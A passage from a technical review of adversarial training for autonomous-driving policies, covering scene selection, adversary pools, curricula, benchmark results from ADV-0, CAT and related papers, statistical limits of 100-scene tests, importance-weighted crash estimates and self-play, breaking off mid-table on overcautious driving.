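where $t$ is the number of simulation steps so far and $T$ is the planned total, one million. The chance is 0 at the start, 45% after 250,000 steps and 90% from 500,000 steps on. The policy therefore learns to stay on the road before it has to deal with many attacks.

The true share of hostile traffic is higher than these percentages. AlignADV stores up to five hostile versions of each recorded scene in the same library as the original, so it may draw a stored attack even when it doesn't generate a new one. Once the library is full, five out of six random draws are hostile. In the second half of training, 10% of drives get no new attack, and a sixth of those would have normal traffic, or about one drive in 60 overall. A quarter of the way through training, about four drives in five would already be hostile, assuming 80 steps per drive.

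AlignADV's policies crashed less in normal traffic than policies trained on log replay, so training against attacks did not appear to make them forget how to drive normally. A likely reason is that each attack changes the path of only one vehicle in a nine-second scene, so the ego car still has to follow the road and respond to other traffic. An adversary that dominates the whole drive, like PAIN's head-on attacker, probably calls for many more normal drives in training.

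Mei and colleagues compared different generators and ways of choosing scenes but did not vary the schedule, so the 90% ceiling is a starting point that hasn't been shown to be the best value.

### Choosing which scenes to train on

Drawing scenes at random takes no extra work, but it uses many drives on scenes the policy already handles. Engineers could rank scenes by a fixed measure of difficulty, but the ranking would not change as the policy learned.

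Past results reflect what the policy has learned, but they go out of date. AlignADV's full library would hold 2,292 scenes, including the hostile versions. If scenes were drawn at random, with 80 steps per drive, each would come up about once every 180,000 steps, and the policy may have changed a great deal between drives.

AlignADV instead predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene, without simulating the drive. The prediction uses three kinds of information:

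- **General behaviour.** The software feeds the policy 149 standard traffic situations and records how it would steer and accelerate in each.
- **Behaviour in this scene.** It takes 20 moments from an earlier drive in the scene and records what the current policy would do at each of them.
- **Expected returns.** The policy's own value networks, which estimate future return, rate those actions, and so do the value networks of two previously trained expert policies.

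A neural network combines these into a predicted chance of success $\hat p$, and AlignADV draws each scene with a probability proportional to $1-\hat p$. If three scenes have predicted chances of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1, their weights are 0.05, 0.4 and 0.9, and AlignADV draws them about 4%, 30% and 67% of the time. It recalculates the weights every 25,000 steps.

The network's predictions were right 72.9% of the time. Of the 10% of cases where it was most confident of a failure, 88.5% did fail. Removing the 149 standard situations lowered accuracy only to 72.8%, so a team that wanted a simpler predictor could probably drop them.

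Mei and colleagues compared the four selection rules using the same avoidable attacks:

| How scenes are chosen | Crash rate in normal traffic | Crash rate against an adversary | Route completion in normal traffic | Steps to get below a 16% crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 77.84% | 692,842 |
| By fixed difficulty | 14.70% ± 2.32 | 35.50% ± 4.37 | 74.47% | 876,497 |
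| By past results | 14.85% ± 1.07 | 34.97% ± 1.85 | 77.13% | 913,249 |
| By predicted success | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 31.37% ± 3.51 | 79.30% | 564,274 |

Predicted success gave the best average in every column, but its gain over random choice in normal traffic was 3 percentage points, or about three of the 98 test scenes, and the spreads overlap. Fixed difficulty and past results did no better than random choice in normal traffic, and both needed more steps to reach the threshold. Random choice is therefore a sensible default for a team that can't build a predictor.

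Using prediction to choose among avoidable attacks let the driving policy reach the same threshold in 40.6% fewer steps than the unconstrained baseline. Much of this saving comes from the avoidable attacks themselves, since choosing among them at random still saved 27.1%. Prediction needed about 19% fewer steps than random choice. These figures count only the driving policy's own training steps, not the work of training the two expert policies and collecting drives to teach the predictor.

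The rule is also risky because it gives the most weight to scenes where a crash is unavoidable. AlignADV can use this rule because it has already removed most of those scenes. Without that filter, it might be safer to weight scenes by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is largest when success and failure are equally likely and falls to zero for scenes that the policy always passes or always fails.

### Keeping a pool of adversaries

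Choosing better scenes doesn't help much if every attack is of the same kind. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky et al., 2020) replaces the single adversary in Pinto and colleagues' method with a population of adversaries.

The motorway example shows why this could help. Suppose the ego car can handle a cut-in by braking hard, which returns 14, or by leaving more room beforehand and braking gently, which returns 12. Training against the cut-in alone favours hard braking. If a second adversary tailgates the ego car, hard braking causes a crash and returns −96, while gentle braking still returns 12. When each adversary appears in half the drives, hard braking averages −41 and gentle braking averages 12, so training favours gentle braking, which works against both.

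Engineers can build a pool of adversaries by training several from different random starting points or by saving the one from each round of the loop. Kulkarni and colleagues tested the second approach. They simulated one ego car and one adversary on a two-lane motorway and ran five rounds of attack and retraining, which they call safety hardening. They compared three ways of choosing the opponent for each drive: always using the latest, picking any saved opponent with equal probability, or picking stronger opponents more often. They measured strength with a rating system borrowed from chess. They applied the same selection rule to both sides, so the adversaries also trained against older driving policies.

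The table gives the final driving policy's crash rate over 100 drives against each of the five adversaries from its training. The last two columns compare the policy's average crash rate before and after hardening.

| Opponents in training | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average | Average before hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 62% | 58% | 61% | 58% | 20% | 52% | 60% |
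| Whole pool, equally | 31% | 43% | 28% | 50% | 39% | 38% | 64% |
| Whole pool, stronger ones more often | 52% | 92% | 56% | 63% | 26% | 58% | 56% |

When trained against only the latest adversary, the policy learned to handle the fifth adversary but lost most of its defence against the others. Its crash rate against the second adversary fell from 87% to 29% in the second round, then rose to 75% in the third and 80% in the fourth. Testing each policy only against its latest adversary would have shown an improvement every time.

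Drawing equally from the pool reduced the average crash rate by 26 percentage points. Most of that reduction came in the first two rounds, which brought the average down to 38%. The average was lowest after four rounds, at 33%, which is a good reason to save the driving policy from every round. However, the final policy trained on the pool did worse against the newest adversary, crashing in 39% of drives, compared with 20% for the policy trained only against the latest one.

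Favouring stronger opponents didn't reduce the average. Perhaps the ratings led to too little practice against some adversaries. For example, the final policy crashed in 92% of drives against the second adversary.

These results are preliminary. Each row uses a different set of adversaries, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Some of the remaining crashes may have been unavoidable, because the adversary could start behind the ego car and every collision counted, whoever caused it. Still, saving old adversaries takes little effort, and sampling from them equally looks better than training against only the newest.

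### Attacking only at critical moments

Besides varying the attacker, engineers can limit how often it attacks within a drive. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CARRL. Its adversary alters the ego car's inputs rather than driving another car, but the same approach to timing may still apply to adversaries that drive.

The ego car has to turn left across traffic at a junction, in a drive of at most 30 steps. The adversary can falsify the ego car's observations in at most five of those steps. At each step, it decides whether to attack and, if so, which acceleration to make the ego car choose. An algorithm then searches for a small error in the observation that would produce that acceleration. Because its attacks are limited, the adversary has to save them for moments when a wrong action is most likely to cause a crash.

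This leaves few attacked samples to learn from, at most 17% of a full-length drive. CARRL therefore stores clean and attacked samples separately and draws equal numbers from both for each training batch, so the policy trains regularly on attacks while still practicing normal driving.

With the smallest errors that Wei and colleagues tested, the CARRL policy crashed in 3.7% of drives, compared with 31.8% for the next-best method. With the largest errors, the figures were 38.7% and 61.3%. In tests without errors, neither CARRL nor an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy crashed, but CARRL averaged 10.98 metres per second, 15% below the ordinary policy's 12.97, so some of its safety comes from driving more slowly.

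Wei and colleagues also trained a version under constant attack. It did worse in clean traffic and against the limited attacks, which they attribute to a lack of clean samples. When tested under constant attack, CARRL had 26.83% fewer collisions than this version but a slightly lower success rate. More of CARRL's drives must have ended without a crash or a completed turn, which looks like hesitation.

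The equivalent for an adversarial driver would be to behave normally for most of the drive and attack for a second or two. That is also closer to how brake checks happen on real roads.

### Searching for a training plan

AlignADV's schedule is based on the assumption that training should become steadily more hostile. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tested many training mixtures to see which produced the best drivers. Each mixture specifies features such as traffic density, speed and following distance. In each of 12 rounds, they trained ten policies, each on its own mixture for 25,000 steps, and then tested them. They built new mixtures from the best ones, and the new policies inherited what the best policies had learned. They call this Lamarckian evolution, after the old theory that offspring inherit skills their parents acquired.

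The full search took 3 million training steps, not counting the tests. Ye and colleagues then averaged the successful mixtures into a fixed plan of 300,000 steps:

| Steps | Traffic | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25,000 | Dense, with short gaps | Keeping in lane and controlling speed |
| 25,000–75,000 | Smooth and well spaced | Steering gently and keeping a gap |
| 75,000–150,000 | Fast, dense and abrupt | Yielding and merging |
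| 150,000–250,000 | Sparse, on more complex roads | Following the road's edges |
| 250,000–275,000 | Slow and well spaced | Avoiding danger early |
| 275,000–300,000 | Calm | Driving consistently |

The plan puts the most aggressive traffic in the middle and ends with calm driving. Policies trained this way averaged 82.7 on a combined score out of 100, compared with 80.1 for CAT's adversarial training, 79.8 for a conventional easy-to-hard plan and 78.6 for log replay.

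The crash results are less clear. In test scenes from the Waymo dataset, the evolved plan had a collision rate of 13.2%, compared with 16.2% for CAT. In scenes from the nuScenes dataset, its collision rate was slightly higher than CAT's (21.9% compared with 20.0%), but it left the road half as often.

Ye and colleagues tested the plan without the search and without the inheritance, but not with its six stages in a different order, so the benefit may come mostly from the mixture of traffic. Nobody has yet compared the plan with AlignADV's schedule in the same test. The search is worthwhile only for a team that will reuse the plan many times, but a short calm stage at the end of training is easy to try.

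### Signs that training is failing

Engineers can detect four common failures by testing each new policy in normal traffic, against the current adversary and against a few others.

| Failure | Sign | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary is too strong too early | The crash rate against it stays high, and good and bad actions get similar returns | Use fewer or weaker attacks at first |
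| The policy overfits to one adversary | Few crashes against the current adversary, many against unfamiliar ones | Vary the attacks |
| Training cycles between weaknesses | The crash rate against an old adversary falls, then rises again | Keep old adversaries in training |
| The policy forgets normal traffic | More crashes or lower route completion in normal traffic | Add normal drives |

In ADV-0's temperature experiment, training with τ near zero or τ = 5 gave worse policies than training with τ = 0.1, which shows that attacks can be too strong or too weak.

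Training could also start with a high τ, which makes the attacks milder, and lower it as the policy improves, though this would need its own test. A reasonable middle stage would be τ = 0.5, which in the earlier example with three equally likely trajectories would select the crash 44% of the time, the car edging out 36% and the harmless trajectory 20%.

An adversary that causes many crashes isn't necessarily good for training. In the ADV-0 experiments, policies trained against the hand-written adversary crashed in 28.7% of drives on average, compared with 24.0% for policies trained with ADV-0. Even when tested against the hand-written adversary, the ADV-0 policies crashed less often (21.7% compared with 27.9%). The hand-written adversary's attacks may have been too similar to each other, as well as too strong.

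Forgetting is easy to miss if engineers track only crashes. A policy that stops at every junction may have an excellent crash rate, so they should also check route completion and average speed. If either falls for several rounds in a row, they can go back to an earlier copy of the policy and continue training with a larger share of normal traffic, or add a penalty for departing from the policy's earlier behaviour.

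## Measuring whether the driving policy became safer

A falling crash rate during training is weak evidence on its own that the policy became safer, because the policy can learn to avoid crashing with one adversary while getting worse at everything else. To support the claim that it is safer, the policy should pass four tests, all on scenes it did not train on.

| Test traffic | Problem it can reveal | What a good result leaves open |
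|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | The policy has forgotten ordinary driving, or avoids crashes by hardly moving | How it copes with hostile drivers |
| The adversary from training | Training had no effect | Whether the policy learned more than one attacker's habits |
| Adversaries it has never met | The policy has overfitted to one attacker | Whether real drivers behave like any of them |
| Dangerous moments from real recordings | The policy can handle only artificial attacks | How it copes with malice, which few recorded drivers will have shown |

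### ADV-0's results in five kinds of traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the ADV-0 paper, includes all four tests. Its experiments use 500 nine-second Waymo recordings, 400 for training and 100 for testing, and run in MetaDrive, a simulator lightweight enough for long training runs. The ego car senses its surroundings through 30 simulated laser beams with a range of 50 metres, so the policy doesn't need to interpret camera images.

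For each training method, the researchers used six reinforcement-learning algorithms and ran each one five times with different random seeds, producing 30 policies. They evaluated these policies on the test scenes in replayed traffic and against four adversaries: ADV-0, CAT, the hand-written one, and SAGE, Nie and colleagues' generator, which ranks feasible trajectories above infeasible ones. The table gives average crash rates.

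| Test traffic | Trained on log replay | Trained against CAT | Trained against ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 20.9% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| ADV-0 | 37.4% | 33.2% | 28.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| SAGE | 33.9% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| Hand-written | 31.0% | 26.1% | 21.7% |
| Average | 32.0% | 27.9% | 24.0% |

The SAGE row is the fairest comparison, because none of the policies had trained against SAGE. Against SAGE, ADV-0 training lowered the crash rate by 7.6 percentage points compared with training on log replay, nearly as much as the 8.5-point reduction against ADV-0's own attacks. ADV-0's policies even did better against CAT than the policies trained against CAT.

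ADV-0, CAT and SAGE all build on the same motion-prediction model, DenseTNT, so SAGE isn't an entirely independent opponent. But the policies improved by 9.3 points against the hand-written adversary, which doesn't use DenseTNT. They seem to have learned something more general than how to avoid DenseTNT's trajectories.

They didn't achieve this by standing still. In normal traffic, route completion rose from 69.2% with log replay to 74.2% with ADV-0.

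These crash rates can be compared reliably only with others in the same table, not with figures from other tests, even in the same paper. In ADV-0's comparison of adversaries, the hand-written one made a policy trained on log replay crash in 69.6% of drives. Here, policies trained on log replay with the same learning algorithm crashed in only 38.1% of drives against it, so the two tests must differ in some important way.

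### The learning algorithm matters too

The averages hide large differences between learning algorithms. These are the crash rates in normal traffic, where each figure is the mean of five training runs:

| Learning algorithm | Log replay | CAT | ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.0% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| PPO | 22.9% | 21.1% | 19.3% |
| PPO-Lag | 21.5% | 19.0% | 14.2% |
| SAC | 21.7% | 17.7% | 13.0% |
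| SAC-Lag | 20.5% | 16.5% | 12.7% |
| TD3 | 21.0% | 16.0% | 18.7% |

The effect of training against ADV-0 depended on the learning algorithm. With SAC, it lowered the crash rate by 8.7 percentage points. With GRPO, it made almost no difference. With TD3, the algorithm that CAT's inventors used, policies trained against ADV-0 crashed more often in normal traffic than policies trained with CAT, so testing TD3 alone could reasonably have led an engineer to choose CAT.

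Changing the learning algorithm also mattered more than changing the adversary. Policies trained against ADV-0 range from 12.7% to 19.3% depending on the algorithm, a gap of 6.6 points, while ADV-0 and log replay differ by 5 points on average. Researchers who test a new adversary with only one learning algorithm could easily mistake a lucky pairing for a better adversary.

The researchers tested the saved version of each policy that had scored best in validation during training. The 400 training scenes and 100 test scenes account for all 500 recordings, so the researchers may have chosen these versions using the test scenes, which would make every method look better than it is. They also gave each method the same number of simulation steps rather than the same computing time. A million steps took 4.0 hours with CAT and 5.9 hours with ADV-0, so CAT might have closed some of the gap if it had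 trained for as long.

### What the fine-tuned planners gave up

ADV-0 also reports fine-tuning two existing trajectory planners, PlanTF and SMART, whose average crash rates fell by about nine points. The rates fell much more under attack than in normal traffic. PlanTF's fell from 42.0% to 29.3% against ADV-0 attacks, but only from 22.0% to 19.9% in normal traffic. SMART's fell from 46.0% to 34.0% under attack and from 25.5% to 23.0% in normal traffic.

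Both planners lost some efficiency. Their score includes a penalty for driving faster or slower than 10 metres per second, and fine-tuning increased this penalty by 18.5% for PlanTF and 8.3% for SMART. The ADV-0 paper attributes this to more conservative speeds. That explanation is hard to reconcile with another part of the score, in which both planners made at least 14% more progress over the same two-second plans. Perhaps they now choose lower speeds near danger and higher speeds elsewhere.

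Neither planner caught up with the policies that learned by reinforcement from the start. This may be partly because the planners make a new plan only once a second. In the motorway example, a planner that had just updated its plan when the adversary braked at second 2 could not react until second 3, which is too late.

### Dangerous moments from real recordings

An adversary can only produce dangers that its designers or its traffic model allow. The ADV-0 researchers therefore searched another 500 Waymo recordings for dangerous or unusual scenes. They used four filters:

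- a time to collision below 0.4 seconds (7.4% of the recordings)
- two road users crossing the same spot less than a second apart (3.4%)
- braking harder than 4 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change of acceleration (3.2%)
- movements that fall into the two rarest of ten groups (5.2%)

On average over the four groups, with other cars that could react, the results were:

| Training | Near misses | Shortest time to collision | Time spent needing to brake harder than 6 m/s² |
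|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 89.5% of drives | 0.59 s | 69.7% |
| CAT | 83.0% | 0.83 s | 44.8% |
| Hand-written adversary | 74.5% | 0.86 s | 48.8% |
| ADV-0 | 63.5% | 0.99 s | 33.7% |

This is the best evidence that the training helps with dangers that no adversary generated. It's still thin because the four groups are small, with about 37, 17, 16 and 26 scenes, judging by the percentages.

The near-miss column also counts only drives without a collision, in which the time to collision fell below one second or the distance fell below half a metre. A policy could therefore lower its near-miss rate by crashing more. The rate was 89.5% for log replay and 63.5% for ADV-0, so crashes could have occurred in up to 10.5% and 36.5% of drives, respectively. The published results for these scenes don't include crash rates.

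ADV-0's policies are unlikely to have crashed that often, since the other two columns show that they kept a larger time margin before a collision and needed emergency braking less. But readers still have to infer whether the policies crashed less in these scenes.

### A guarantee that is too weak to use

The ADV-0 paper offers a theoretical reason to expect good results on real roads as well. It proves a lower bound on the expected return there:

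$$J_{\text{real}}\;\ge\;J_{\text{adv}}-\frac{\gamma V_{\max}\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}$$

$J_{\text{adv}}$ is the policy's expected return against the adversary, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest return the policy could expect from any state. $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversary's driving and the original traffic model. Intuitively, if a policy does well against an adversary that drives much like ordinary traffic, it can't do very badly in ordinary traffic.

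The bound is sound under its assumptions, one of which is that real traffic stays close to the traffic model. But the numbers make it useless as a safety guarantee. The experiments use $\gamma=0.99$, returns reach about 50, and the paper reports a divergence of 0.27 after two million training steps. Taking 50 for $V_{\max}$, the subtracted term is

$$\frac{0.99\times50\times1.41}{0.01}\times\sqrt{0.27}\approx3{,}600$$

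A policy that averages 46 against the adversary is thus guaranteed a return of at least about −3,600 on the road, even though it would lose only 10 points by crashing at once. The divergence would have to be about 0.0000005 to bring the subtracted term down to 5 points, and such an adversary would be practically indistinguishable from normal traffic. The formula gives a reason to penalise unusual driving by the adversary, but the evidence for safety has to come from the tests.

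### CAT's original results and a further check

Zhang, Li and colleagues reported the first results for CAT in 2023. They also used MetaDrive, with 400 Waymo scenes for training and 100 for testing, and trained every policy with TD3. They tried log replay, CAT, hand-written attacks, and a fixed set of attacks generated before training.

| Training | Crash rate in normal traffic | Crash rate against CAT | Route completion in normal traffic |
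|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Hand-written attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Fixed attacks | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| CAT, adapting to the policy | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

Training against hand-written attacks reduced crashes, but the policy also covered 10 points less of its route than the log-replay policy (last column). CAT reduced crashes more, with almost no loss of progress. However, its only adversarial test used its own adversary, so the experiment couldn't detect overfitting to that adversary.

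A later experiment, *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), starts with the collision. It places a new car against the ego car at a random moment and angle, and a neural network then predicts backwards in time how the new car could have got there. A filter rejects cars that turn too sharply or wait for the ego car to arrive. The random placement produces varied attacks, whereas CAT tends to find the same attack repeatedly in a given scene.

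The policies were trained with TD3 on 500 scenes, using eight random seeds, and tested on 100 unaltered Waymo scenes and 100 scenes with an Adv-BMT attack.

| Training | Collision rate in normal traffic | Collision rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo recordings only | 14% | 30% |
| With fixed CAT attacks | 14% | 29% |
| With fixed Adv-BMT attacks | 11% | 25% |
| With CAT attacks that adapt | 10% | 22% |
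| With Adv-BMT attacks that adapt | 9% | 22% |

Fixed CAT attacks made almost no difference here. Attacks that adapted to the policy's latest behaviour helped with either generator, as they had in CAT's original experiment. With these adaptive attacks, the choice of generator hardly affected the collision rate. These results favour spending effort on updating the attacks rather than on designing a more sophisticated generator.

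Adv-BMT's main claim is a 20% lower collision rate than earlier methods. In normal traffic, that is a drop from 14% to 11%, or three fewer scenes with a collision in every 100.

CAT lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by 6.5 percentage points in its original experiment. Later tests found reductions of 5.0 points in the ADV-0 experiments with TD3, about 4 in Liu and colleagues' and 2.7 in Mei and colleagues'. The consistent reductions are encouraging, but the tests are not fully independent. All of them use Waymo recordings, and some share researchers. Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou worked on both CAT and Adv-BMT, and Wei Ma and Jian Sun on both ADV-0 and AlignADV. A replication with a different simulator and dataset would be more convincing than another result of the same kind.

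### How much 100 test scenes can show

As with AlignADV, one percentage point here is about one test scene, so ADV-0's five-point improvement over log replay in normal traffic is a difference of about five scenes in 100.

The ± figures in these papers don't settle whether such differences are real, because they only measure how much the result changes when the researchers repeat the training with different random seeds. Every repetition uses the same 100 test scenes, so the figures don't measure how much the result would change with a different 100. For a crash rate near 20%, the choice of scenes alone adds an uncertainty of about 8 points in either direction.

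Comparing two policies on the same scenes is more precise than that, because a scene that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. What matters is how many scenes changed. Suppose one policy crashes in 21 scenes and the other in 16:

- If the second policy avoids five of the first one's crashes and adds none, a difference at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time.
- If it avoids ten and adds five new ones, the figure is about 30%.

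The crash rates are the same in both cases, so papers should also report how many scenes changed from crash to success and how many changed from success to crash. A larger test set would help most.

If each policy were tested on a separate set of scenes, a team would need about 2,000 scenes per policy to reliably detect a fall in the crash rate from 15% to 12%. Nine-second simulations take much less compute than training, so teams have little reason to stop at 100 scenes.

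### What the gains imply for a deployed car

Even the best of these policies crash in about a tenth of normal drives. At 10 metres per second, a nine-second drive covers 90 metres, so a crash rate of 15.9% means one crash about every 570 metres.

Human drivers crash far less often. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States, and as many as one per 24,800 kilometres in harder places such as San Francisco. The comparison is unfair to the policies, because the researchers chose scenes with complicated interactions and the replayed cars don't brake to avoid others. But even if only 1% of the road were that difficult, and the policy drove the rest perfectly, it would still crash every 57 kilometres.

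ADV-0's 24% relative reduction in normal-traffic crashes is not a valid estimate for a robotaxi. A policy that crashes every few hundred metres has many basic faults, and almost any extra practice might fix some of them. A deployed car presumably no longer has those faults. Its remaining crashes may come from sensors, rare objects or situations that no nine-second recording contains, and adversarial training in MetaDrive addresses none of these.

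The gain could also be larger for a mature policy. It has already learned what it can from normal traffic, so experience with hostile traffic may be the main thing it still lacks. The experiments started from weak policies, so they can't be used to decide between these possibilities. A better test would take a policy that rarely crashes in normal traffic, train it against an adversary, and estimate its crash rate on the road before and after the training.

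### Converting test crashes into a road crash rate

Such an estimate can't simply count crashes against the adversary, since the adversary attacks far more often than real drivers do. Importance weighting corrects for this. Let $x$ be something another car might do, $p(x)$ its frequency on real roads, $q(x)$ its frequency in the test and $c(x)$ the chance that the ego car crashes when it happens. Then

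$$\text{road crash rate}=\sum_x p(x)\,c(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over test drives in which each crash counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a crash. Here is an invented example:

| Other car's behaviour | Frequency on the road | Frequency in the test | Weight | Crash chance, old policy | Crash chance, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.989 | 0.1 | 9.89 | 0 | 0 |
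| Cuts in gently | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.033 | 1% | 1% |
| Cuts in and brakes hard | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.0017 | 30% | 10% |

In 1,000 test drives, the old policy crashes about 183 times, 3 after a gentle cut-in and 180 after a hard one. Weighting these crashes gives 3 × 0.033 + 180 × 0.0017, or about 0.4 crashes, so the estimated road crash rate is 4 in 10,000 drives. For the new policy it is 2 in 10,000. Training cut the crash rate in the test by two thirds but only halved the estimated road crash rate, because it didn't help with gentle cut-ins.

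Weighting also reduces the number of simulated drives needed. Estimating the old policy's road crash rate to within about 10% would take roughly 250,000 drives in ordinary simulated traffic, compared with about 2,300 in the weighted test.

Now suppose the new policy also brakes for no reason in one of every 2,000 uneventful drives, and another car hits it. The crash rate in the test stays at 6.3% because the test contains few uneventful drives. On the road, however, the rate rises from 2 to about 7 in 10,000 drives, which makes the new policy worse than the old one. This increase shows up only when the test results are weighted.

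Which policy is safer depends on how common hostile driving is. If hard cut-ins happened in 3 of every 1,000 drives instead of 1, the old policy would crash in 10 of every 10,000 drives and the nervous one in about 9, so the nervous policy would be safer. Engineers can't get this rate from the surveys of aggressive driving, so they would have to estimate it from long recordings of ordinary traffic.

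The method also requires that the test sometimes include every behaviour that can cause a crash on the road. ADV-0's attack tests don't meet this requirement, because they always select the most harmful of 32 trajectories. The other 31 have a test frequency of zero, so no weight can account for the crashes they might cause. The published crash rates under attack therefore can't be converted into road crash rates.

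### Dense reinforcement learning

Weights can become extremely small or large on long drives. If the adversary chooses an action ten times a second for 20 seconds, the drive's weight is the product of 200 ratios. That product is less than one billionth if every ratio is 0.9 and about 190 million if every ratio is 1.1. A few drives with very large weights can then determine nearly all of the estimate.

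Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*. This is the research behind the University of Michigan's test-track experiment. Their simulated cars drive like ordinary traffic except at critical moments, when a neural network sets the probability that a car makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Most of the ratios are therefore 1.

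To train this network, they cut the uneventful moments from the simulated drives and joined the critical ones together, following Liu and Feng's remedy for the curse of rarity.

In experiments on motorway and city test tracks, the method needed between a thousand and a hundred thousand times less driving than an ordinary test to estimate the crash rate. This speeds up testing but doesn't by itself make the car safer. The same weighted test could, however, compare a driving policy's crash rate before and after adversarial training, which would answer the question that the MetaDrive experiments leave open. Its estimates are only as accurate as the model of ordinary traffic used to calculate the weights.

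### Training without a hostile driver

A team that wants a safer policy may not need a malicious adversary. In self-play, every car in the simulation runs a copy of the same policy and tries to reach its own destination. The main advantage, described in *TerraZero* (2026), is that the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, so the interactions get harder without anyone designing them.

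Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* points out that driving is probably different. When two copies of a driving policy collide, both lose, so they have a strong incentive to cooperate.

The largest demonstration is GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues published in 2025. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), its policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and leaving the road. That is about 120 times the distance between human crashes in San Francisco. The incident rate is also far lower than one crash every 570 metres, but the tests were too different for the two results to show which method is better. GIGAFLOW's policy was tested in traffic made up of its own copies,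 which all drive by the same unwritten rules.

GIGAFLOW's result is also hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes a similar approach using PufferDrive, an open simulator, as a step towards putting a car on the road in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance, though the researchers had changed the training and were not trying to match its benchmark scores.

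Much of self-play's appeal is its speed. ADV-0 ran about 170,000 simulation steps an hour on two graphics cards. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that simulators such as GIGAFLOW and PufferDrive run hundreds of thousands of steps a second. At 200,000 a second, the million steps of an ADV-0 training run would take five seconds. The hardware and the way of counting steps differ, but a self-play policy can clearly get far more practice. Some of ADV-0's advantage over log replay might disappear if the log-replay policy trained on a thousand times as much driving in varied traffic.

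Camera images slow self-play down again, because the neural network has to process every frame. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* therefore replaces direct reinforcement learning with a version of DAgger, in which a policy learns from an expert's corrections in situations the policy reaches through its own driving. The resulting policies drove robustly on real-world benchmarks after a small adjustment for real images.

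The main worry is that copies of a policy may settle on habits that no human shares. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. One remedy is to reward the policy for driving as a model of human traffic would, and another is to mix in some imitation of recorded drivers. *TerraZero* argues that imitation ties the policy to the recordings, which self-play was partly meant to avoid. It also notes that GIGAFLOW used only synthetic maps and gave all its cars the same dynamics.

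A policy trained among copies of itself will seldom meet hostile driving such as brake-checking. A car that brake-checks another delays itself and risks a crash, so a policy rewarded for reaching its destination has no incentive to learn the manoeuvre. Varying the cars' rewards can produce pushier drivers, but they are still rewarded for arriving, whereas the adversary specified earlier is rewarded when the ego car fails.

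The two approaches could be combined, with self-play producing the competent base policy that adversarial training needs. A first experiment that takes little compute would be to run CAT against a finished self-play policy. CAT works with any driving policy because it needs only a record of the path the ego car took. A few thousand scenes would show whether millions of kilometres of driving among cooperative copies of itself had also prepared the policy for a driver trying to make it crash.

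## Unwanted driving habits learned from hostile traffic

A policy trained against a simulated driver built to make it crash may learn to handle that driver but still drive badly in ordinary traffic. It might drive too slowly, brake for vehicles that pose no threat, swerve into someone's path or start cutting in on others. Researchers have measured the slow driving several times. There are plausible mechanisms for the other three habits, but hardly any data.

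### Overcaution

Caution earns a higher average return in training because attacks are common there. In the motorway example, the cautious policy returns 19 in normal traffic and 14 under attack, while the policy that never brakes returns 20 and −96. The cautious policy has the better average once more than about 0.9% of drives are hostile. The training is meant to produce this caution, but the policy may keep giving up speed after doing so has stopped making it safer. Unavoidable crashes make this more likely, since only extra distance helps against them. The reward for making progress is the main limit on caution.

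Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, trained a policy that had no such reward. As in their 2020 tests, the adversary drives the car in front, and the ego car starts with a policy that learned by imitation to stay two seconds behind. The adversary's speed stays between 12 and 30 metres per second. At each step it earns 1 divided by the headway, which is the gap divided by the ego car's speed, so it earns 0.5 at a headway of 2 seconds and 2 at half a second.

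The ego car's policy then trained to make the adversary do badly. It minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ego}}=-\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\,|a-a_{\text{orig}}|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss the adversary is trained to minimize, $a$ is the ego car's pedal action, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and $a_{\text{orig}}$ is the action the original policy would have taken in the same situation. The second term penalizes departures from the original policy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

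To test robustness, Kuutti and colleagues trained five new adversaries against each finished policy, for 2,500 drives each. The last column gives the average number of crashes per adversary.

| Training | Average headway in normal traffic | Crashes in normal traffic | Crashes against new adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no adversary | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 |
| One fixed adversary, no penalty | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 |
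| One fixed adversary, with penalty | 3.30 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| One adversary that keeps learning, with penalty | 2.02 s | 0 | 1,150 |
| 5 learning adversaries, with penalty | 1.99 s | 0 | 456 |
| 10 | 1.99 s | 0 | 224 |
| 25 | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 |
| 50 | 1.99 s | 0 | 320 |

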